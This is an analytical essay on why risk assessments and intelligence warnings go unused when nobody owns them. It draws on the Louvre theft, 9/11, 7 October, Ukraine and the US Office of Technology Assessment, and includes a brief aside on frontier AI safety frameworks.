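# Why risk assessments go unused when no decision-maker owns them

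## What it means to use a risk assessment and to own one

A risk assessment is an evidence-based judgement of what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Governments, companies and public bodies commission assessments to help them decide what to build, permit, repair or stop. Since the 1970s, researchers who study how organisations use the findings have reported that good ones often change little. One explanation is that the findings reached nobody who had both the power and the obligation to act on them. More familiar rival explanations include unclear evidence, politics and cost.

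In a recent case, thieves robbed the Louvre museum in Paris on 19 October 2025. They rode a lifting platform up to a riverside balcony, broke through a French window and took jewels worth an estimated 88 million euros. Some years earlier, experts from the jeweller Van Cleef & Arpels had audited the gallery's security. Smithsonian Magazine's *Louvre Robbers Escaped With Less Than a Minute to Spare* reports that they had identified the same balcony as a weak point because a thief could reach it with an extendable ladder. In *La protection du patrimoine national et la sécurisation des musées*, the report of the parliamentary inquiry into the theft, Portier and Corbière (2026) call it a cruel irony that the audit described the method the thieves would use.

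The museum had acted on part of the auditors' advice. They had recommended equally strong glass in the display cases and the windows, an outer grille, and cameras and infrared beams along the balcony. According to government inspectors' sworn testimony in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), the museum replaced the display cases but never strengthened the window to match, because different directorates ran the palace and the exhibition spaces. One inspector estimated that the window held for three seconds and a display case for more than thirty.

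### What counts as use

Carol Weiss, an American sociologist, spent much of her career studying how officials use research. Her central claim in a 1977 article, according to Conaway in *Carrie Conaway recommends*, was that officials turn to research less for solutions than to "orient themselves to problems". In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, Weiss (1979) distinguished seven meanings of "use", though most later work uses only three.

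Instrumental use means using a finding to make a decision. *Climbing the Ladder* defines this more strictly as a single study leading someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Conceptual use means that a finding changes how people think about a problem, whether or not anyone can trace a decision to it. Symbolic use means using a finding to justify a decision already made. People can similarly use an unfinished study to justify putting off action. Portier and Corbière quote a July 2024 Louvre document recording that the museum was refusing requests to replace obsolete surveillance and alarm equipment because a master plan for security equipment was on its way. Work on the plan had begun in 2017.

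Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, criticise the habit of looking only for instrumental use, which assumes a lone decision-maker who has a question, searches for evidence and applies it. Their criticism is fair for social research, where a slow change of outlook may be the most valuable result. It applies less to a risk assessment, because the loss can occur at any time and a change of outlook among staff does not prevent it unless someone also acts, for example by fitting thicker windows.

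Even for instrumental use, what an organisation does is a poor guide to whether anyone used the evidence. Weiss found this when she studied DARE, a programme in which uniformed police officers taught American schoolchildren to refuse drugs. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*, notes from a lecture she gave, reports that 60 to 80% of school districts had the programme while evaluations were finding that its pupils were no less likely than others to use drugs as teenagers. Weiss picked four states that had run statewide evaluations with random assignment, took four districts in each, and interviewed the people who chose the drug programme. Some had kept DARE knowing what the evaluations had found. They had never expected an hour a week to change how a teenager behaved five years later, and they valued the programme because children got to know a police officer. Others trusted local anecdotes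 over the studies. By then, eight years after the first results, many districts were cutting back or dropping the programme.

A count of districts still running DARE would have grouped people who had a considered reason for keeping it with people who had never opened an evaluation. The two cases need different remedies. A finding is unused when nobody with a say in the decision weighed it, and the problem is then somewhere in how findings get to those people. If someone weighed it and chose otherwise, the finding was considered and rejected, and the next step is to examine their reason, which may be a good one.

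The Louvre's new display cases were an instrumental use of the audit. The museum rejected the window grille, and its reason was poor. It had removed the grille in 2003 and considered putting it back in 2018 and 2019, but decided against it because staff believed that firefighters needed the window for access. Nobody asked the firefighters, who later told the inspectors that they would have accepted a grille with an automatic release. After a change of management in 2021, the audit went unused. Neither the general administrator nor his deputy knew of it when the inspectors interviewed them.

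### When acting is worth the cost

Whether a rejection was reasonable depends on what the decision-maker stood to gain by acting. The simplest standard is the cost-loss rule. Let p be the probability of the harm, L the loss that a precaution would avoid, and C the cost of the precaution. Then the rule is to act when

p × L > C.

L is only the avoidable part of the damage. If a flood wall would prevent half of a 2,000 million loss, L is 1,000 million.

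Suppose an assessment gives a 5% chance of a loss of 1,000 million, which a precaution costing 20 million would prevent. The expected loss is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 million, more than the precaution costs, so the organisation should pay for it. Now suppose one department makes the choice, and it would pay the whole cost from its own budget but bear only 30% of the loss, with the rest falling on other departments or the public. Its own expected loss is 0.05 × 300 = 15 million, less than the 20 million cost, so it doesn't take the precaution.

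That department has read the assessment correctly. The precaution costs 20 million and the organisation stands to lose 1,000 million, so acting is worthwhile for the organisation once the probability of the loss passes 2%. The department would bear only 300 million of the loss, so its threshold is about 6.7%. Between those two probabilities, the organisation ought to act, but the precaution would cost the department more than its own expected loss. More research does little to help. If the assessors revise the probability from 5% to 6%, the department's expected loss rises only from 15 million to 18 million, which is still less than the cost of acting. At 5%, the decision changes if the department's share of the loss goes above 40%, if somebody else pays more than 5 million of the cost, or if the choice moves to a person who answers for the whole 1,000 million. Where several bodies could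 each pay for the precaution, each has a further reason to wait for the others.

The rule is a simplification because it treats a 5% chance of losing 1,000 million as equivalent to a certain loss of 50 million. An organisation that could not survive the larger loss would sensibly spend more than the rule allows. In practice, people also often disagree about p. But the rule does help avoid the mistake of judging a decision by its outcome. At a probability of 1%, the expected avoidable loss in the example is 10 million, and declining to spend 20 million is the right decision even if the accident then happens. Hindsight also skews the record, because when an organisation ignores a sound 5% warning, nothing happens nineteen times in twenty and no inquiry follows. Most of the well-documented cases of neglected findings therefore come from the one time in twenty when the accident happens.

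### What makes someone an owner

Risk managers use the term "risk owner" roughly to mean the person whose own weighing of costs and benefits leads to the right decision for the whole organisation. ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management, describes risk owners as people with the accountability and authority to manage a risk. The 2004 edition of the Orange Book, the UK Treasury's guide for government departments, calls for every risk to have an owner with enough authority to make sure it is managed, even if someone else does the work. Both definitions include power and accountability, but neither emphasises money and staff, and a person can have full authority over a risk without a budget to reduce it. IRGC's *Risk Governance Deficits* (2010), a policy brief from the International Risk Governance Council in Geneva, lists both resources and decision-making power among the things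 risk management needs to succeed.

To own a risk, a person must have the authority and resources to act on it and be accountable for the outcome. Someone listed on the risk register who lacks any of these is an owner in name only. A common example is a safety manager who must report on a hazard every quarter but cannot halt the work.

IRGC's *Risk Governance Deficits* (2009) describes how large organisations divide a problem among specialised units, which is efficient for each piece but can leave "no one" accountable for the whole. On 28 September 2003, a tree caused a Swiss power line to trip, which overloaded a second line that could safely carry the extra current for only about fifteen minutes. The Swiss operators tried and failed to reconnect the first line, then phoned their Italian counterparts to ask them to import less power. It is unclear whether they mentioned the lost line, and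 the Italians could not detect the loss themselves. The blackout that followed affected more than 56 million people, and investigators attributed it largely to how the national operators shared responsibility for cross-border flows.

Ownership can also fail when one body has two conflicting jobs. When bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, appeared in 1986, Britain's agriculture ministry was responsible for both food safety and the prosperity of cattle farming. The safety measures it considered would therefore hurt the industry it was supposed to promote. In 2000 the government moved food safety to a separate agency.

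The Louvre is a less clear case because its security formally did have an owner. Jean-Luc Martinez, president of the museum until 2021, told parliament in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 52* (2026) that security was a matter for the president. He had briefed his successor, Laurence des Cars, over about a week and left her all his files. Asked whether he had alerted her to anything urgent in security, he answered no, not particularly. His head of surveillance, who stayed on, testified that he had spent an afternoon showing the new management the weak points and that they clearly understood the problem. The inspectors, however, found that four or five directorates were involved in security and none was in charge of it, much as an outside audit had found in 2017. Each year the board approved a risk map that scored intrusion at 8 out of 64, in the green zone, while the Van Cleef &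 Arpels auditors had marked an armed break-in dark red. Ministère de la Culture's *Enquête administrative confiée à l'IGAC à la suite du vol*, a summary of the inspectors' first findings, called for clearer responsibilities. The museum had a president who had power over security and was answerable for it, but no procedure required anyone to show her the auditors' finding.

### From advice to veto

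The table lists five levels of strength for such a procedure, from a finding that the decision-maker may ignore to one that stops the activity.

| Step | What the decision-maker must do | What follows from silence |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory finding | Nothing | The activity goes ahead and nobody need say why |
| Duty to consider | Take the finding into account before deciding | The activity can go ahead, but a challenger may demand proof that someone weighed the finding |
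| Duty to respond | Answer in writing, usually by a deadline, without having to accept the finding | The activity can go ahead, but outsiders can see that the answer is missing |
| Override with reasons | Follow the finding, unless a named person with the right to do so decides otherwise and says why | The finding stands |
| Precondition | Obtain a favourable finding or an approval first | The activity stays blocked |

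Under a duty to respond, people can tell a rejected finding from an unused one because the rejection is documented. An override rule makes a larger change, because an organisation that does nothing then complies with the finding by default, whereas before it could carry on as it was. The rule also creates an owner almost automatically, since somebody has to sign the override.

Stronger steps have drawbacks. A rule that forced the organisation to take the precaution would waste 10 million on average if the true probability in the worked example were 1%. People whose findings can halt a project will probably also come under more pressure to soften them. The Louvre audit was purely advisory. The jeweller had carried it out as a form of patronage, and the museum did not have to respond.

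AI developers now produce findings that could fall on any of these steps. A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, often whether it could help cause serious harm, for instance by guiding a novice towards a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network without human help. A safety case, long used in hazardous industries, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An evaluation measures an ability but doesn't determine what anyone should do about it. To close that gap, several companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that link dangerous capabilities to safeguards and decisions. These frameworks usually set thresholds in advance, which are levels of capability or risk at which a stated action is due. Whether a threshold binds anyone depends on who may decide that the model has reached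 it and who may waive the action.

### Other explanations for non-use

Missing ownership is easy to blame after a disaster, because someone can always say that nobody was in charge. There are at least five competing explanations for why an assessment went unused, and the council's two studies also describe most of them.

Ambiguous evidence may also explain why a risk assessment goes unused, but in the case of BSE, ambiguity is hard to separate from ownership. Expert groups advising on the disease could say only that harm to human health was "unlikely", and the ministry that had to interpret the word also had an industry to protect. By September 2009, the human form of the disease had killed 165 people in Britain. According to the council's brief, ambiguity tends to become a reason for inaction when the information is inconvenient. If ambiguity alone explained the inaction, clear findings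 would get a response whoever received them.

Each false alarm costs money to investigate and lowers confidence in the next warning. Neglect should therefore be worst where recent warnings have proved false, even among recipients who have full power to act and a duty to reply.

Political explanations for unused risk assessments are that the harm may appear only after decision-makers have left, and that preventive measures are less visible than other projects. Asbestos can take up to fifty years to cause disease, far longer than any minister or company director expects to stay in post. At the Louvre, the chief inspector remarked that a renovation is easier to present than six hundred digital cameras. The president's letter of appointment focused on visitors and international prestige and mentioned security only in passing.

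It can be hard to tell whether an organisation failed to act on a risk assessment because of cost. Between 2018 and 2024 the Louvre spent 105.4 million euros on acquisitions and 26.7 million on maintenance and bringing the building up to standard. This suggests that it had the money, although management could not have moved all of it because a rule reserved 20% of ticket income for acquisitions. Sometimes an organisation lacks the staff or equipment to act. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency had 15 to 20% of its posts vacant before Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, and a duty to respond to assessments would not have filled them. The Louvre's project manager for the security plan made a similar technical argument, that extra cameras were useless until the museum had rebuilt the network behind them.

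The most useful evidence comes from cases that differ only in who received the finding. The Louvre is a small example. The display cases and the window were in the same gallery, and the same auditors wrote about both in the same document, so neither ambiguity nor weariness with false alarms can easily explain why the museum dealt properly with the display cases but not the window. Cost might explain it, since a window in a listed palace is harder to alter than a display case. Some at the museum claimed that the heritage authorities would never have allowed the grille, but the inspectors found that nobody had asked the authorities.

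## Intelligence warnings and the people they are addressed to

Intelligence agencies exist largely to produce risk assessments, and public inquiries have examined in detail several warnings that governments failed to use. A warning usually begins with a report from a collector, such as a spy, a diplomat or a technician intercepting phone calls. An analyst compares it with other reports and writes a judgement of what they mean together. Editors decide whether the judgement deserves the time of a policymaker or commander, who reads it and decides what to do. The warning can stop at any of these points. The collector's agency may keep the report to itself, the analyst may misread it, or the editors may decide not to pass the judgement on. The final reader may disbelieve the warning, or believe it but assume that somebody else is dealing with it.

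*The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's official report on al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001, describes how intelligence reached senior American officials that year. Each morning the president and a handful of officials received the President's Daily Brief, six to eight short articles on subjects chosen by CIA staff. A wider group got a second brief, which usually contained less detail in order to protect sources. This group included Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, and the heads of domestic law enforcement, the attorney general and the director of the FBI.

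### Distance and closeness

For decades American intelligence officers have argued about how close analysts should be to the people who read their work. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, helped run a large wartime research unit. After the war the State Department scattered its analysts among the policy bureaus, and Kent resigned. In a 1949 book he argued for keeping analysts in a separate organisation. According to Davis's *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, Kent thought good management could fix most problems of working directly for policymakers, such as trivial errands that left no time for research, but he saw no cure for the tendency to bend analysis towards what the boss hoped or feared.

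Kent also wrote that intelligence nobody heeds is "useless", and he conceded that too much distance from policymakers was a greater danger than too little. So he wanted analysts to constantly seek their guidance on what they needed to know. Later he leaned further towards independence, and warned a colleague that analysts who spent time among policy officials would "begin to serve power rather than truth".

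Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who reviewed Kent's book in 1949, thought Kent had misunderstood the job. He thought analysts were preoccupied with predicting events, as if the future were already fixed. He wanted them to identify the factors that would decide an outcome and that the United States could influence. This was a minority view at the time, but it bears on whether anyone can use a warning. An official who learns that a government will probably fall in six months also needs to know which loan or which general could prevent it in order to decide what to do.

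Robert Gates, who headed the CIA's analysis directorate from 1982 to 1986, had worked on the National Security Council staff and observed that CIA analysts knew how every government worked except their own. He wanted every assessment to state what it implied for American policy, and he wanted analysts "down in the trenches with the policymakers". Davis, who was teaching experienced analysts at the time, recalls that they regularly invoked Kent's name to resist Gates.

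Those who wanted analysts closer to policymakers and those who wanted them kept apart could each point to damage. *Policymakers Perspective on Intel* recounts how Ambassador Robert Blackwill told a class of intelligence managers in 1987 that as a policy official he had never read the CIA directorate's analytic papers. He said the papers didn't help him because the analysts didn't know his aims, or even that he was one of a handful of people deciding some European questions. The danger of closeness came up at Gates's confirmation hearings, where former analysts told the Senate that he had forced reports into a hard anti-Soviet line. The Nation's *The Evil Abstraction* considered two of them credible when they testified that he had blocked dissenting reports and promoted shoddy ones.

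Gates had described such pressure himself in *The CIA and American Foreign Policy* (1987), writing that policymakers ask carefully phrased questions, withhold information and occasionally try to intimidate analysts. He thought the best protection was that Congress read the same assessments, which would expose any slant. Separate institutions also offer some protection, but only while the people running them want them to. In May 2025, according to Lawfare, the director of national intelligence dismissed two senior analysts over an assessment of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua, and the CIA later retracted 19 finished assessments.

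Both remedies apply to the analyst and don't change the reader's obligations. Gates reported that a policymaker who dislikes an assessment usually ignores it. He also quoted William Webster, then director of the CIA, as saying that policymakers could ignore, tear up or throw away the agency's judgements but could not change them. That almost perfectly describes an advisory finding, whose independence is fully protected but which nobody has a duty to answer.

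Regular meetings can help get officials to read intelligence estimates. Davis credits President Eisenhower's National Security Council meetings with this effect, because the estimates went into the briefing books for meetings the president chaired. Under President Kennedy, who worked less formally, the analysts were often too late. Davis is a CIA veteran generalising about whole decades, and he warns that there were many exceptions. Still, the change he describes came from how presidents ran their meetings and had little to do with where the analysts sat.

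### Noise, false alarms and receptive readers

In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, examined why the United States failed to foresee Japan's attack on its Pacific fleet in December 1941. She found that American officials had relevant signals, but also many that pointed to a Japanese advance into South-East Asia or Siberia. Bureaucracy slowed some of the good signals, secrecy rules kept others from people who needed them, and nobody at the centre put them together. Her best-known argument is about this noise, but the economist Thomas Schelling added a point about ownership in his foreword. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) quotes him as saying that surprise includes "responsibility so poorly defined or so ambiguously delegated that action gets lost".

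Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, concluded that reorganisation cannot prevent failures of strategic intelligence. He argued that people can reasonably read the evidence in more than one way, and that reforms decay once the disaster that prompted them has faded. In his account, leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. He found that the standard remedies, such as worst-case analysis and appointing a devil's advocate, either take too much of leaders' time or create new problems.

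In May 1973, Israel's military command thought an Arab attack was more likely than it did that October, but no attack came then. David Elazar, the chief of staff, complained that after being wrong in May he could no longer argue effectively with the intelligence officers. In October he was right, but he failed to persuade his colleagues. He had about as much authority over Israel's defences as any soldier could have, but because of the false alarm he lacked the influence he needed to use it.

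Some arithmetic makes the problem clearer. Let p be the chance of an attack in a given month before any warning arrives, h the chance that analysts warn when an attack is coming, and f the chance that they warn when none is. After a warning, the probability of an attack is

p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f).

Suppose p is 1%, h is 90% and f is 10%, which would be a good record for an intelligence service. The formula gives an 8.3% chance that a warning is true, so eleven warnings in twelve are false. By the cost-loss rule, a response is then worthwhile only if it costs less than about a twelfth of the loss it would avert. Posting extra guards might be worthwhile when calling up the reserves would not be. A reader who doesn't act on most of these warnings may therefore be weighing them correctly. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Pate-Cornell, 2015) uses the same kind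 of updating to study whether an analyst should alert a decision-maker now or wait until more is known.

The formula also helps explain Dahl's findings in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, which compares successful and foiled attacks. In his cases, foiling an attack depended on precise tactical intelligence about that attack and a decision-maker willing to act on it. He argues against the common view that agencies fail because they lack imagination or do not piece together the information they have. Intelligence officers presented information before both Pearl Harbor and the Battle of Midway six months later, he finds. Admiral Nimitz listened before Midway, whereas the commanders at Pearl Harbor had not been receptive to the idea of an air attack from carriers. Dahl's terrorism cases include a foiled plot against New York in 1993 and the successful bombings of two American embassies in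 East Africa in 1998.

More precise intelligence lowers f, the false alarm rate. If false alarms fall from 10% of quiet months to 1%, the probability of attack after a warning rises from 8.3% to about 48%, and most precautions become worth taking. A commander's receptiveness also depends partly on p, the probability he gave an attack before the warning. If he started at 0.1% instead of 1%, the same precise warning raises his estimate to only about 8%. He can therefore fail to act even if he owns the risk and reasons correctly from his starting estimate.

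Broad strategic analysis also has to compete with senior officials' own assessments of the world. An analyst who agrees with them adds little, and when an analyst disagrees, they tend to prefer their own reading. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* cites research finding that American intelligence gave clear warning of the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leaders largely failed to recognise the warnings because they were pursuing policies that conflicted with them. If that is right, ambiguity cannot fully explain why warnings go unused, though it is easier for historians to call a warning clear than it was for the people reading the cables at the time.

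In *Warning about war*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2020) treated a warning as an attempt at persuasion. They studied how the governments of the United States, Britain and Germany, as well as the UN, the EU and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, received warnings about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. They included warnings from journalists and charities as well as from officials. They found that persuasion depended on the kind of conflict, the political context and the relationship between the person warning and the person warned, which goes against the habit of blaming unreceptive leaders who lack political will. In King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019), Meyer asked whether earlier writers had exaggerated how good the warnings were and underestimated how hard it is for officials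 to know whom to believe.

### The summer of 2001

Throughout the spring and summer of 2001, American agencies received reports that al-Qaeda was planning something very large. President Bush asked his briefers several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. Two CIA analysts who helped write the reply saw a chance to say that the danger at home was current and serious. The reply, "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in US", appeared in the president's brief of 6 August. It was the brief's 36th item that year on Bin Ladin or al-Qaeda and the first about a possible attack inside the country.

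"Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", an article in President Bush's daily intelligence brief of August 6, 2001, mentioned surveillance of federal buildings in New York and activity consistent with preparations for hijackings. It gave no date, target or recommendation. It ended by saying that the FBI had about 70 full investigations under way and that the CIA and FBI were looking into a call about a group of Bin Ladin supporters in the United States. Bush told the 9/11 Commission that he found the 70 investigations heartening. He regarded the article as historical and did not recall discussing it with the attorney general. Neither the National Security Council nor Richard Clarke's interagency counterterrorism group met in response to it.

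Bush had more power to act than anyone else in the government, so the case does not fit a simple version of the ownership explanation, in which the warning never reaches anyone with power. But the brief assigned no action. Nobody had to come back to the president with a plan for protecting airports or a reason for not having one. The list of investigations also gave him grounds to think that the FBI was already dealing with the matter.

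The government responded very differently to threats abroad that summer. On 21 June, US Central Command raised the alert level for its troops in six countries to the highest setting. The Fifth Fleet left port in Bahrain, the State Department closed the embassy in Yemen, and operations to disrupt al-Qaeda cells involved 20 countries. Commanders and ambassadors were each responsible for a particular place and had prepared measures they could order when a threat rose. At home, Clarke met officials from the immigration service, the aviation regulator, the coast guard and other agencies on 5 July. They recalled being told not to pass the information to their field offices. The immigration official asked for a version she could share but never received one. On 9 July, 37 officials from 27 bodies were told to "exercise extreme vigilance". The 9/11 Commission concluded that the domestic agencies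 "did not have direction, and did not have a plan to institute".

The contrast favours the ownership explanation, but commanders in the Gulf had better information than officials in Washington as well as clearer responsibilities, because the specific threats in the president's morning briefings before August were all overseas. The comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

In January 2000 the CIA followed Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda operative, to a meeting in Malaysia, then lost track of him and a companion, Nawaf al-Hazmi, in Bangkok. The two men flew to Los Angeles that month. The CIA knew that Mihdhar had an American visa, but neither man went on a watchlist until late August 2001. The FBI was still looking for them on 11 September, when they helped hijack the plane that struck the Pentagon.

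When the 9/11 Commission asked who had the job of managing the case, a senior CIA official replied that everyone involved was responsible. The head of the agency's al-Qaeda unit recalled that he had not thought it was his job to direct what should be done. In this and its other examples, the Commission found, "no one was firmly in charge of managing the case". Ambiguity is a weaker excuse here than for the August brief. The agency had names, and adding two names to a watchlist took almost no effort, so even a modest probability of harm would have justified it. Noise remains a partial excuse, since overworked officers were handling many such cases and this one did not stand out at the time.

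The 9/11 Commission was wary of its own hindsight, and its *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004) quotes Wohlstetter's remark that it is "much easier after the event to sort the relevant from the irrelevant signals". Clarke testified that warnings about terrorism numbered in the tens of thousands, probably hundreds of thousands, and that one more warning, about a suicide hijacking, would have looked like speculation. Aviation security analysts had considered a suicide hijacking in 1999 and judged it unlikely because they thought hijackers would want to bargain for prisoners.

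Clarke had tried to settle who would act. In 1998 he ran an exercise in which terrorists loaded a small jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could launch fighters but would need the president's permission to engage, and that no mechanism existed for getting it. The exercise ended without a clear resolution. In January 2001 he asked for a decision at the highest level on whether al-Qaeda was a "first order threat", and a week before the attacks he was still asking. Nobody requested a national intelligence estimate, the agencies' formal joint judgement, to force the debate. The last one on terrorism dated from 1997 and mentioned Bin Ladin in three sentences.

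### Israel before 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas and allied groups broke through the fence around Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took some 250 hostages. In November The New York Times reported that Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan of about 40 pages, which Israeli officers code-named Jericho Wall, more than a year before the attack. The plan described an opening rocket barrage, drones to disable cameras and automatic guns along the border, and a mass crossing by paraglider, by motorcycle and on foot. It circulated widely among military and intelligence leaders, who judged that Hamas could not carry out an operation of that size.

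In July 2023 an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit warned that Hamas had just held a day-long exercise resembling its plan to attack Israel. A colonel in the division responsible for Gaza praised her work but called the scenario imaginary and advised waiting, which she disputed in a reply. The night before the October 7 attack, senior commanders discussed several unusual signs from Gaza, including the activation of Israeli SIM cards, but did not order a general alert.

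Missing ownership explains little of this. The division existed to defend that border, and its officers read the warning. One of them answered the analyst in writing, so a duty to respond would have changed nothing. In the terms used for the Louvre audit, they considered the finding and rejected it. The officers seem to have thought a large attack very unlikely from the start, since the prevailing view was that Hamas was deterred and preferred quiet. *Michael Handel, October 7 and the Theory of Surprise*, in Military Strategy Magazine, observes that the raid still seems to defy strategic logic, which would have made it harder to believe in beforehand.

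Ownership matters at one point, where the colonel could reject the analyst's warning without referring the disagreement to anyone more senior. The New York Times could not establish whether the prime minister had seen the plan. A rule requiring such disputes to be referred upward might have put the question to someone who could move brigades. But that person would probably have shared the colonel's assumptions, as most of the leadership did.

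### The United States and its allies before the invasion of Ukraine

By the autumn of 2021, American intelligence agencies had concluded that Russia was preparing a large invasion of Ukraine. President Biden sent the director of the CIA to Moscow in November to warn the Kremlin. That month the National Security Council formed the Tiger Team to plan responses to everything from a limited incursion to an attempt to take Kyiv. Before Russia attacked on 24 February 2022, the administration shared intelligence with allies, declassified some of it, sent Ukraine more weapons, prepared sanctions and moved its embassy out of Kyiv.

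Britain largely agreed with the American assessment, while French and German officials doubted it until very late. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv on the morning of the invasion and had to leave by road. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, later told Le Monde that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would come at a monstrous cost to Russia and that Moscow had other options. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, publicly complained in January that talk of imminent war was causing panic.

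All these governments had full authority over their own policy and were warned by the same ally at about the same time, but they differed in whether they believed the warning. The troops were visible on commercial satellite images, so the argument was mainly about President Putin's intentions, and Betts's point about ambiguity applies most strongly to intentions. Earlier false alarms probably also affected their judgment. Russia had massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then partly withdrawn them, and American claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war had proved false. This fits Meyer and colleagues' emphasis on the relationship between source and recipient.

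Cost is harder to rule out as an explanation. Germany bought more than half of its imported gas from Russia, so acting on the warning would have been more expensive for Berlin than for Washington, and people more readily doubt a conclusion that would be expensive to act on. Ownership helps explain how quickly the Americans moved once they were convinced, because a named group was responsible for turning the assessment into plans. Those plans did not prevent the invasion, and Washington was badly wrong in expecting Kyiv to fall within days.

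### What a collection of failures leaves out

*Early Warning Revisited* notes that research on strategic surprise has relied mainly on analyses of intelligence failures. One reason, according to Grabo's *Warning Intelligence*, is that disasters like Pearl Harbor are impossible to miss, while officials can rarely prove that a warning prevented one, and much of the evidence stays classified. A successful warning can even look wrong, because the enemy may call off the predicted attack once the target is on guard.

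Studying only failures cannot show that warnings go unused because nobody owns them. Suppose a historian studies 20 surprise attacks and finds that in 16 of them nobody had been assigned to act on the warnings. If the same was true in 80% of the cases where governments did respond in time, the missing owner does not explain the failures, and the historian has only described how governments usually work. A collection of failures also cannot show how many equally alarming reports the same officials rightly set aside.

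Dahl's comparison with foiled attacks is a large improvement, although he could include only plots that somebody discovered. Labelling a commander "receptive" afterwards is also risky, because the clearest evidence that he was receptive is that he acted. The Ukraine case avoids part of the problem, since several governments received much the same warning and responded differently. But the warning had an owner in every one of those governments, so we cannot tell from it what difference an owner makes. To find out, a researcher would need to select warnings from an agency's files without knowing how they turned out, and record who could have acted on each one and whether anyone was obliged to, but agencies keep most of these files secret.

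## Technology assessment for legislatures

Assessments written for legislatures are easier to study than intelligence warnings, because most are public and so is much of what their readers did next. A committee that commissions a study is also well placed to act on it, because it chose the question and can propose a law in response.

The best-known body of this kind was the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which the US Congress set up in 1972 to get early notice of the good and bad effects of new technologies. Legislators had also wanted advice from outside the executive branch. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees often had to rely on the scientists who had devised a programme and would spend the money if Congress approved it. According to the Congressional Research Service's history, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, OTA produced about 750 assessments, background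 papers and other documents before Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

### How the office worked

An assessment usually began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee, who could act alone or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. OTA's governing board could also request a study, as could the director after consulting the board. The board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, and the director was a non-voting member. If a government department withheld information, OTA's staff could ask board members for help. A former programme head recalls in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that a board member could, if necessary, issue a subpoena on behalf of a standing committee.

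For most of its existence, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) could employ no more than 143 staff, so it relied heavily on contractors. Panels of outside experts and interest groups helped define each study, and outside reviewers checked the draft. The process could take 18 months or more. OTA then released the report to Congress and the public at the same time.

Reports by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) set out several policies and the likely consequences of each, but OTA could not recommend one. This made the reports weaker than ordinary advisory findings, which at least contain advice. The committee that had requested a report did not have to hold a hearing on it, reply to it or explain why it had done nothing. The 1972 act declared it essential that Congress consider the consequences of technology, but it gave nobody the job of checking whether Congress had.

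### What neutrality protected and what it cost

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had good reason to leave out recommendations. Jon Peha, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2006 that many members of Congress want a trustworthy account of the options so that they can make up their own minds, not someone to tell them what to do. Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* connects experts' behavior with the structure of the institution they serve. An adviser to one minister can share that minister's aims, but OTA served two parties in two chambers and risked losing half its clients whenever it took a side. The approach seemed to work. A 1991 study by two Washington think tanks, quoted in Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019), found OTA credible with both parties, largely because of "its efforts to avoid taking firm stands on policy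 issues".

The office was neutral about policy, but it still came under attack when its technical findings were unwelcome. In the 1980s it published work that cast doubt on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of setting out to discredit the plan. John Gibbons, the director, asked three analysts to review the disputed study. They praised it and told him not to withdraw it. Heritage then objected that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence. Senator Jesse Helms was still attacking the office over the subject in 1988.

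Because the reports were neutral, they gave readers no proposal to accept or refuse. If an assessment describes four ways to store a toxic waste and the committee does nothing, it has not rejected anything, and an outsider cannot tell whether its members weighed the options or never opened the report. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* notes that both sides in a floor debate often quoted the same OTA report. Supporters took this as proof that the office was supplying facts fairly, but one would also expect it if members had settled their positions beforehand and were looking for supporting passages.

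### How committees used the reports

Whiteman (1985), in *The Fate of Policy Analysis in Congressional Decision Making*, distinguished three ways committees use analysis. In substantive use, members have no firm position and form one from the analysis. In elaborative use, they refine a position they already have, and in strategic use, they defend one. Whiteman's scheme separates the first two types, which are usually grouped together as instrumental use.

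Weiss interviewed committee staff for *Congressional committees as users of analysis* (1989) and found that they knew of a great deal of analysis and used it mainly for political advantage. They also took it seriously as a warning of problems and as guidance on particular issues. She saw little sign that it changed how they thought about a problem, although she had earlier argued that this was the main way officials use research. Staff valued information more when they knew the source and understood the source's political motives, which was awkward for an office that tried to have no such motives.

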